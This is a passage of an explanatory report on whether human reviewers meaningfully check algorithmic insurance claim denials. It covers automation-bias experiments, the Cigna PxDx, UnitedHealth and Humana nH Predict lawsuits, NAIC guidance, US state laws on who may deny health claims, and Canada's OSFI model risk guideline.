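Limiting reviewers' workload is the least tested remedy, though it may matter most to insurers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research finding that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the obstacles to effective oversight. But none of the trials above compared reviewers handling 30 files a day with reviewers handling 300, so a regulator can't use them to set a maximum.

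### From the laboratory to the claims desk

Because the experiments use random assignment, researchers can say with some confidence that the wrong advice caused the extra mistakes. They also know the right answers, which an insurer's log does not contain. However, an insurer cannot use the results to predict what percentage of wrongful denials its own staff will catch.

One difference is how often the software is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half of their cases, and the radiologists in 12 of 40. The error rate in the example of 10,000 denials is 8%, and a real system's rate could be lower. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. In Dell'Acqua's formal model of this problem, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people make less effort as AI improves, so a person and a very accurate system can together produce worse results than a person and a less accurate one.

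Time is another difference. Six cases in 75 minutes leaves over 12 minutes for each, which is longer than many claims reviewers get, and the law students had more than twice as long as court staff. If people miss errors under these conditions, a hurried reviewer may well miss more. But a nurse who has reviewed knee operations for ten years may notice things that a student would not. An experiment that ends the same day also can't show whether reviewers become careless over months, and *Man and machine* calls for longer studies of how overrides change over time.

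Participants in most experiments also have no manager who wants a particular answer. A press release on ResponseSource describes a laboratory study in which managers set bonuses for people who could follow or reject an AI recommendation. The managers wanted the recommendation followed even when it was worse than the alternative. Real reviewers may also worry about their jobs. TechSpot reports that employment among American claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. A reviewer who expects job cuts may not want to be known for disagreeing with the software.

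An insurer can avoid many of these uncertainties by testing its own reviewers, for instance by planting files with known wrong recommendations among the real ones. It should include some correct denials too, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would get a perfect score.

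## 2022 to 2026: US lawsuits over claim denials made with algorithms

Outsiders seldom see how insurers' staff review claims, so much of the evidence comes from leaked records and lawsuits. Since 2023, patients have brought class actions against Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, three large American health insurers. The patients allege that the insurers used software to decide whether to stop or refuse payment, and that staff either approved the result without checking it or could not depart from it. All three companies dispute this.

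The main rulings so far decide only whether the cases can continue. At this stage, judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so a ruling against an insurer doesn't establish that it did what the plaintiffs say.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify certain tests and procedures. When a doctor bills for one of them, software checks the patient's diagnosis against the list. Cigna pays matching claims automatically and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims, to be denied as not medically necessary.

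Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

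The counts come from a Cigna spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each medical director handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The average time is harder to check, and the doctor who did 50 claims in ten seconds was working six times faster than the average. But a more precise figure would make little difference, because without the patient's records, a medical director could not have learned much more by looking at the screen for a full minute.

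PxDx also made small claims worth denying, because a denial needed only an electronic signature. Normally a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to review it, which protected patients with small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test.

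One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

### Cigna's reply

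Cigna (2023) responded in July of that year that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In its fuller statement, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. It also says 94% of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service.

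These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about five million in two months. The 94% figure doesn't show whether the other 6% should have been denied, or whether a doctor considered them. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, which contradicts what its former employees said.

Cigna's request to dismiss the patients' lawsuit quoted Muney's remark that PxDx let it "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. This defence is reasonable if a diagnosis code is enough to decide whether a test was necessary, because a doctor would then add little by reading the file. Van Terheyden's case suggests that the code is not always enough.

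Cigna also says that PxDx uses no algorithms or AI, and its formal answer to the lawsuit again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). PxDx compares codes with a fixed list, so it could fall outside rules that apply only to AI or to statistical models. The label matters less to the patients' complaint, which is that no doctor made the decision.

### A doctor who only pushes the button

Cigna's plan documents stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably interpret the documents as letting an algorithm decide "so long as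 a medical director pushes the button".

California law also provides that only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent to assess the case, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna made the same argument about this law, and Drozd rejected it again. He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. Like the European data protection authorities' test for token involvement, his reasoning depends on what the doctor does, not on who signs the letter. He took the 1.2-second figure from the complaint and has not found that it is accurate.

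Drozd did weigh evidence on one question of fact, whether PxDx had processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that patients receive a separate letter whenever PxDx leads to a denial, and that these three had no such letter. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed the three patients' claims and that they could not sue over its use. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

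Patients who suspect that human review was only a formality will often have this problem, because the insurer holds the records of who or what made the decision. Even a letter that mentions PxDx may not help. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received one in 2016 but says he learned what Cigna was doing only when he read ProPublica's article in 2023.

### nH Predict and the length of nursing care

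The cases against UnitedHealth and Humana concern more expensive care. Both companies sell Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Both have used nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients, according to the summary of the Humana case in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

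Such an estimate could be accurate on average and still wrong for many individuals. If most similar patients go home after 16 days, the tool might predict 16 days for someone who needs 30 because of an infection. The prediction harms a patient only when someone uses it to end payment, so the main dispute is about how freely staff can disagree with it.

In the *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Humana's customers accuse it of using AI "in place of real doctors". They allege that employees could not deviate from the AI tool, nH Predict, and that Humana disciplined and fired those who did. Reviewers in that position would lack the authority to override it, even if they had the skill and time. McKnight's, a nursing home trade publication, reported that Humana called the claims false when it asked the court to dismiss the case.

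UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota recorded in its *Order* (2026) the company's view that this idea was a "faulty premise", and left the question for later.

The same order cites a Senate investigation. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding is stronger evidence than an allegation in a complaint, but it does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says, and the court accepted on the evidence before it, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. If the Senate's figure includes those facilities,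 the tool cannot directly explain all the increase.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

In the lawsuits, UnitedHealth's customers allege that over 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and over 80% for prior authorisation, according to Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. Humana's customers make a similar allegation about appeals. Neither figure measures how often nH Predict wrongly estimates the length of a stay. Social media posts often present the 90% figure as the error rate of an AI that UnitedHealth uses to deny care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, described a new wave of such posts in September.

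Very few patients appeal. The Humana complaint puts the share at roughly 0.2% of policyholders, according to the legal news site JD Supra. PBS reported the same percentage from federal data on more than 49 million denials in 2021, but did not present the data as specific to Medicare Advantage. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, according to documents ProPublica obtained. Even at that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would go unchallenged.

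An insurer that issues 10,000 denials and receives appeals against 0.2% of them has 20 appeals. If it loses 18, the reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be almost anything:

| | Wrong denials among the 20 appealed | Wrong denials among the other 9,980 | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly patients with strong cases appeal | 18 | 482 | 5% |
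| Patients who appeal are typical | 18 | 8,982 | 90% |

The first row is probably closer to the truth, since people are more likely to appeal when their doctor tells them the insurer made a mistake. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal, because they are too ill or would rather pay the bill than go to the trouble.

A reversal does not always mean the original decision was wrong, either. The patient may have supplied records the first reviewer never had, or the insurer may have given in because a hearing would cost more than the claim. Repeated appeals can also distort the count. Humana allegedly denied one patient, Sharon Merkley, the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she won an appeal. Her case could count as several reversals, and the total leaves out patients who gave up after the first denial.

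ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a committee chair in the House of Representatives, wrote to Cigna citing official data on prior authorisation in which about 80% of certain denials were overturned. She suggested that if the figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx might be making patients pay for tests their insurance should cover. The figures may not apply to PxDx, because it checks claims for cheap tests after treatment, while prior authorisation happens before.

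A high reversal rate among appealed denials is still a good reason to investigate. To estimate the error rate for all denials, an insurer could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample, including those that nobody appealed. If they found that 40 of 400 denials were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

### Why patients sue over a broken promise

Federal law often prevents patients from suing under state law for the cost of care that they think an insurer wrongly refused to cover. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs benefit plans that employers provide, overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans. The Medicare Act replaces state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency. Congress wanted national plans to follow one set of rules, but this means patients lose some remedies that state law would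 otherwise give them.

Cigna's customers made two kinds of legal claim that ERISA did not block. The first was under ERISA itself, which requires those who run a plan to follow its terms. If the customers win on this one, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims. The second was under California's law on who may deny care. ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd decided that this law qualified. It applies specifically to health insurers and changes what they can sell, because Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a health professional decides what is medically necessary.

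Medicare Advantage customers have based their lawsuits mainly on the insurers' documents. UnitedHealth told its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The Minnesota court allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue because they concern that statement rather than Medicare's rules. It dismissed several other claims based on state law.

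Humana also argued that patients must first complete Medicare's own appeals process. The Kentucky court excused them, partly because of their allegations about it. Patients who win an early appeal allegedly receive a new denial and have to start again. If a case reaches an administrative law judge, Humana allegedly tends to pay before the case can go further. Together, these practices would prevent nearly all patients from completing the process and reaching a court.

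Under the contract route, an insurer that promises a doctor's review and does not provide it may be liable, while one that promised nothing might not face the same claim. An insurer could respond by improving its reviews or by removing the promise from its documents. Removing the promise would not exempt it from a law like California's, and other states have since passed their own laws on who may deny care.

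The plaintiffs also don't have to prove that any particular denial was wrong. The judge in the Humana case read most of the claims as alleging that customers paid for individual assessment and did not get it. The proposed class for the contract claims includes people who never made a claim for benefits. A verdict for the plaintiffs could therefore establish that Humana's reviews were a formality without showing how many patients it wrongly denied coverage.

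### What UnitedHealth must disclose, and where the cases stand

UnitedHealth asked the Minnesota court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

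In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on why it developed nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also provide documents on any savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order also covers performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for medical directors and the care coordinators who make recommendations, going back to November 2017.

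The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code or the medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The staff records may be more useful for judging whether the human review was real. If UnitedHealth rewarded employees for staying close to the predicted length of stay, or disciplined them for exceeding it, that would be good evidence that they were not free to disagree with the prediction. Records showing that staff often extended care beyond the prediction without penalty would support the company. The order gives this material to the plaintiffs but does not make it public.

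*The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed all three cases in January. The surviving claims below come from the latest rulings and filings described here.

| Insurer | Claims that survived | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Breach of duty under ERISA (three patients) and California unfair competition law (two of the three) | Cigna filed its answer in May 2025 |
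| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Dispute in August 2026 over a new defence |
| Humana | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud | On a list of tracked cases in August 2026 |

The Cigna row is based on the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), and the Humana claims come from Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Georgetown Law was still tracking both cases in August 2026.

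In the UnitedHealth case, customers argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by doctors they were promised. On 10 August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the customers replied that the company had known about their overpayment argument since 2023 and had raised the defence more than a year after the deadline. If the court allows the defence and it succeeds, the customers could lose their claim to the overpaid premiums even if they prove that software replaced the doctors.

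## 2023 to 2026: US insurance regulators and state laws on who decides a claim

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether its doctors really reviewed their claims. State insurance regulators can ask an insurer about its reviewers without waiting for a lawsuit, and since late 2023 about half the states have told insurers to prepare for such questions. A growing number of states also have laws on who may refuse a health claim. Together, these rules cover much of what people sometimes assume SR 11-7 covers for insurers.

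### The written programme that regulators expect

On 4 December 2023 NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can issue to its own insurers. NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that, whatever tools they use, their decisions must at a minimum not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". Decisions made with a fixed list of diagnosis codes would have to meet that standard too, so an insurer gains little here by arguing that its software is not AI.

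The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. An insurer that ignores it breaks no new rule, but may find it harder to show that it followed existing laws, such as those on unfair claims settlement.

The NAIC expects every insurer to maintain a written programme for the AI that makes or supports its regulated decisions, from underwriting to claims and fraud detection. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. The programme should include an inventory of predictive models, validation, checks for declining accuracy, staff training and a way of telling customers that the insurer uses AI. An insurer that buys software should investigate the vendor and, where possible, get a contractual right to audit it.

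A bank's model risk manager would recognise most of that list. The main difference is that NAIC wants insurers to guard against harm to consumers, whereas SR 26-2 is about financial harm to the bank. Even so, NAIC measures potential harm by its "adverse economic impact". That works for a refused car claim, where the driver loses mostly money, but it may greatly understate the harm to a patient who goes without a cheap but necessary treatment.

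The NAIC lets insurers match their controls to their own assessment of the risk. One of the five factors they should consider is how much humans are involved in the final decision. An insurer whose software denies claims by itself would therefore need stronger controls than one whose staff decide. This is sensible if the staff catch mistakes, but the factor covers only the extent of human involvement, not its quality.

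Suppose two insurers use the same tool, which wrongly recommends refusing 5% of claims. The first lets the tool refuse claims automatically and, because that is risky, has experts re-examine 500 files a month. The second requires a nurse to confirm every refusal and has experts re-examine only 50. If the nurse never overturns a refusal, the second insurer's customers are worse off, because the insurer relied on the nurse's review to justify checking fewer files.

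Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* counts 24 states that have adopted the NAIC model bulletin. Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, counts 23 states and Washington, D.C., which is probably the same total. States can adapt the wording, but some have barely changed it. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) follows the NAIC's wording almost exactly, apart from references to the state's own laws.

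### A questionnaire for examiners

An insurer's written programme may not describe how it handles claims in practice, so in 2025 an NAIC working group proposed a standard set of questions for examiners. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, have been testing it since March 2026. Some use it in examinations they had already planned, and others use it as a separate questionnaire. The group first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool but later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026).

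NAIC's draft *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts. In the first, the insurer counts its AI systems by activity, such as claims, underwriting or prior authorisation, and counts the models that directly affect consumers. These include models that only "augment" a person's decision, so an insurer must count such a model even when an employee makes the final decision.

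The second part covers the written programme. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer should explain whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how staff find and correct errors, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. The remaining parts cover high-risk models, which the insurer identifies by its own criteria, and data.

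The question about staff cuts could be the most revealing. If an insurer with 4,000 refusals a day introduces AI and cuts its reviewers from 40 to ten, each reviewer has 400 refusals to check a day instead of 100. The insurer could truthfully answer that a human was in the loop both before and after, but an examiner who knew the number of refusals and reviewers could work out that reviewers now had a quarter of the time for each refusal.

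Whether examiners will learn this much depends on how they use the questions. The supplement is optional, states can change it, and NAIC says the questions about insurers' programmes create no new requirements for insurers. The answers are also confidential, so a claimant would not see them.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurance, told the working group in August that the most consistent answer he hears about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were putting this into written procedures. Imsirovic replied that it mostly came up in conversation and that he had seen little documentation, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He also said that when the output matters, as with a claim summary for an adjuster, the reviewer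 needs enough information, time and authority to question it.

Insurers objected to the questionnaire before the trial began. One letter in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* criticizes the wording as very broad and suggests that NAIC's privacy group would be better placed to handle the questions about data. Hilton's *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (2025) reported in December that regulators were going ahead but expected to need more drafts. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), Ommen told critics that nobody has to use the questions, and that regulators want to understand what companies are doing and "what controls are in place".

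The industry is reasonably concerned about duplication, since a national insurer could face a slightly different questionnaire in every state. The newer draft partly addresses this by letting insurers offer an existing inventory of their systems instead of filling in the first table, and a regulator may accept answers that the insurer has already given to another state. The working group planned to take comments on two more drafts and adopt a final version at NAIC's autumn meeting.

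Connecticut, one of the twelve states, may go beyond asking questions. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that the state had proposed requiring insurers to test their AI on an ongoing basis and have a way to halt its unauthorised actions. These measures would help to control a faulty system, but neither would require a person to review each file.

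### New York and Colorado on underwriting and pricing

New York wrote its own guidance instead of following NAIC's bulletin, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*. The state's Department of Financial Services issued the letter on 11 July 2024. It applies to AI and to consumer data that insurers get from outside sources. Foley & Lardner (2024) note that it covers health maintenance organisations and the State Insurance Fund as well as ordinary insurers, but only when they use these tools in underwriting and pricing, so it does not cover claims.

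Insurers must document a three-step assessment before they rely on such a tool (Alston & Bird, 2024). They check whether it disproportionately harms a protected group. If it does, they look for a legitimate reason, and then for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose. For example, a life insurer might find that a score based on shopping data leads it to refuse twice as many applicants from one ethnic group. It would have to show that the score helps predict deaths, and then consider whether medical records would predict them equally well with less disparity.

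In the New York letter, human oversight means corporate governance, with the insurer's leaders responsible for how it uses AI. This approach suits the problem because this kind of discrimination is visible only across many applicants, but it does not assure an individual applicant that anyone has read their file.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models. The state's insurance regulator wrote governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. Like the New York letter, these rules are mainly about finding and correcting unfair patterns.

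### Who may refuse a health claim

State legislatures write most of the rules about denying individual claims, and almost all of these rules apply to health insurance. Digital Health Insights, citing the health research organisation KFF, reported in April 2026 that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists thirteen states, seven of which passed their laws in 2026.

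The table compares three laws with a Florida bill that failed.

| Law | Decisions covered | Who must decide | What the reviewer or software must consider | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Medical necessity in health insurance | Licensed doctor or other competent licensed health professional | The patient's own clinical history and circumstances | May assist, but cannot issue the denial |
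| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | Health claims and prior authorisation | Licensed doctor | The individual case, using independent medical judgment | Cannot be the only source for a denial |
| Washington SB 5395 (2026) | Prior authorisation, including public employees' plans | Licensed doctor or other licensed health professional | Clinical history, the treating provider's recommendation and individual circumstances | Cannot be the sole basis for a denial |
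| Florida HB 527 (failed in 2026) | Claims in health insurance, workers' compensation and other lines | "Qualified human professional" | The facts and the policy terms, independently of AI | Could not have been the sole basis for a denial or reduction |

California's conditions apply to the software as well as the reviewer. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, an insurer's tool must treat patients fairly, be open to inspection by state agencies and undergo periodic review. This combines case review with monitoring, so the state can look for a faulty pattern across denials even if a doctor signed each one.

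Arizona's law, in force since July, covers more than AI. It bars an insurer from relying solely on "any other source" in place of a health care provider's independent review, so an insurer could not base a denial only on a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that it ensures "a doctor, not a computer, is making medical decisions".

Washington's law, which took effect on 11 June 2026, gives the most detail on what the reviewer must read. The National Law Review describes it as one of the most comprehensive. The reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* adds that the AI must be fair, comply with privacy law and remain subject to audit.

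Maryland's HB 820, from 2025, adds a requirement that insurers report every quarter whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software in making an adverse decision, according to the American Medical Association. A regulator could use these reports to study the software's effects. For example, if patients won 60% of appeals against denials that involved software and 30% of those against other denials, the insurance commissioner would have a reason to investigate, though the difference might come from the kinds of treatment involved. As in California, any tool for utilisation review must take account of the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

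The Kansas researchers list Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska as the four states that passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny prior authorisation or decide that care is unnecessary. That description is a little too strong for Maryland, at least, since the state regulates such tools and requires reports on them.

Alabama's SB 63, another law passed this year, took effect in October. It bars coverage decisions made solely by AI and requires insurers to disclose when they use AI, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Iowa's law took effect in July. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect a year later. Utah will require insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state and on their websites.

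Some older laws have the same effect without mentioning AI. In New York, a "clinical peer reviewer" must make every adverse decision in utilisation review, so software cannot make one alone. *State AI Health Tracker*, a guide to these laws, explains that the reviewer may be a licensed doctor or a health professional from the same profession and specialty as the person treating the patient. Matching the specialty matters because a licensed eye doctor with enough time to review the case may still be a poor judge of a knee operation.

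### What "sole basis" leaves open

A rule that AI must not be the sole basis for a denial has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. An insurer could argue that any human contribution, even a signature, means the software did not decide alone. European data protection authorities fixed this with their test for token involvement, but an American state would need its own regulator or courts to do so.

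A rule that names the person who must decide is better, but it still leaves room for argument. Cigna argued that its doctors had decided because they had signed, and a federal judge rejected that reading at an early stage of the case. A rule that lists what the reviewer must consider is harder to evade. If an insurer's log shows that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, the insurer could not credibly claim that the doctor had evaluated the patient's history, the treating provider's advice and the patient's circumstances.

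None of these laws appears to set a minimum review time per file or a maximum number of files per day. Legislators may have been right to avoid such limits, since confirming that a form is missing takes less time than reviewing a disputed diagnosis, and researchers have not established what a safe workload would be. But without them, a regulator will have to use the circumstances of each case to show that a review was inadequate.

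### Florida's attempt to cover other insurance

Laws on medical necessity do not cover property claims, such as one for a flooded kitchen. Florida came close to requiring human review of such claims. Its bill covered workers' compensation carriers and insurers generally, as well as health maintenance organisations, according to the legislative staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill by 18 votes to none.

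The Florida House of Representatives bill *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have made a qualified human professional responsible for every decision to deny or reduce a claim. If AI had helped to process the claim, that person would also have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software and check the accuracy of its output. The bill did not require that person to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a method that some researchers consider promising, but this might have been the easiest way for an insurer to show that the analysis was independent.

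The bill would also have required insurers to keep better records and state in each denial letter that AI was not the only factor, according to the *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026*, published by Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby that opposed the bill. At a committee hearing, an insurance industry witness argued that existing law and adjuster licensing already protect consumers, and recommended that the regulator study the subject first. This account of the hearing comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill requiring human review before AI‑assisted insurance denials*, a machine-written summary with a disclaimer that it may contain mistakes.

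The witness had a point, since Florida's claims laws apply to adjusters whether or not they use AI. However, a licence shows that an adjuster has some training. It doesn't show how heavy their workload is or whether they are free to disagree with the software. A study could be valuable if the regulator tested how many wrong recommendations adjusters catch, but less so if it only asked insurers whether they had adjusters.

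According to the same summary, the committee removed the word "algorithm" from the bill to avoid accidentally covering underwriting systems. As a result, the duty to analyse a claim independently would have applied when an insurer used AI or machine learning, but perhaps not when it used a fixed list of rules. In either case, a qualified person would have had to make the decision.

The Florida bill to require human review of insurance claim denials died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). A companion bill died in another Senate committee the same day. Floridians whose car or home claims are denied must therefore rely on general claims law.

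### Patients whom state laws miss

These state laws mostly do not cover Medicare Advantage members, because federal law governs their plans. Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require the plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

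The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied these rules to software in guidance from February 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it cannot stop paying based on that prediction alone. If a tool like nH Predict estimates 16 days, the plan must still check on day 16 whether the patient is well enough to go home.

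These rules are stricter than most of the state rules because they require a qualified reviewer and also list what the decision must take into account. A plan's reviewers may still not feel free to depart from the prediction, which is the issue in the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana. Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on health insurers' use of AI as relatively sparse overall.

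Another gap in state protection affects many workers at large employers, which often pay their employees' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer only to handle the claims. ERISA generally exempts such plans from state insurance law, even though its exception for insurance regulation let Cigna's patients use California's. If the same insurer used the same software to deny claims from two patients in Seattle who work for different companies, only the one whose employer bought insurance would have the full protection of Washington's new law.

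### Federal pressure and Colorado's second AI law

In December 2025 President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months later states were increasingly doing so, while Congress had stalled. Overriding a state law generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not a president's warning. A 1945 federal law gives state insurance rules extra protection against federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance. State laws that apply to AI in every industry are more exposed to being overridden by federal law.

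Colorado's general AI law became the main test. The state passed it in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026, and later postponed it to 30 June. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, the US Justice Department intervened, and a federal court issued an injunction. On 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

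Colorado dropped the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, but kept duties that more directly affect people who are refused. The replacement law covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Companies must tell people before using it and, after an adverse outcome, explain the decision and how to request more information, including what data the software used. They must also offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration" on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*.

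As under the GDPR, the review happens on appeal. But the "material influence" test covers more decisions than the GDPR's "solely" test, because software can materially influence a decision even when a person takes a real part in it. A company therefore has less to gain from adding a token reviewer.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Insurers also have to work out how the law fits with the state's insurance rules on algorithms. Health insurers have to do the same with HB 1139, a law on AI in utilisation review that takes effect on the same day.

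## 2023 to 2027: Canada extends model risk guidance to insurers

Unlike the American bank regulators, OSFI supervises insurers as well as banks, so it could extend its 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions to insurers.

OSFI published a draft of the new Guideline E-23 on 20 November 2023 and took comments until 22 March 2024. It published the final version on 11 September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, and firms asked for three years. OSFI allowed just under 20 months, noting that many institutions had already started work. It also removed pension plans from the guideline's scope, partly because other guidance on pension risk already exists.

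The guideline covers life insurers, property and casualty insurers (which sell home and car insurance) and the Canadian branches of foreign insurers.

### A broader definition than the American one

OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The assumptions may be "judgmental", so a model does not have to involve advanced mathematics. A fixed list like Cigna's PxDx would probably count as a model in Canada but might not under SR 26-2.

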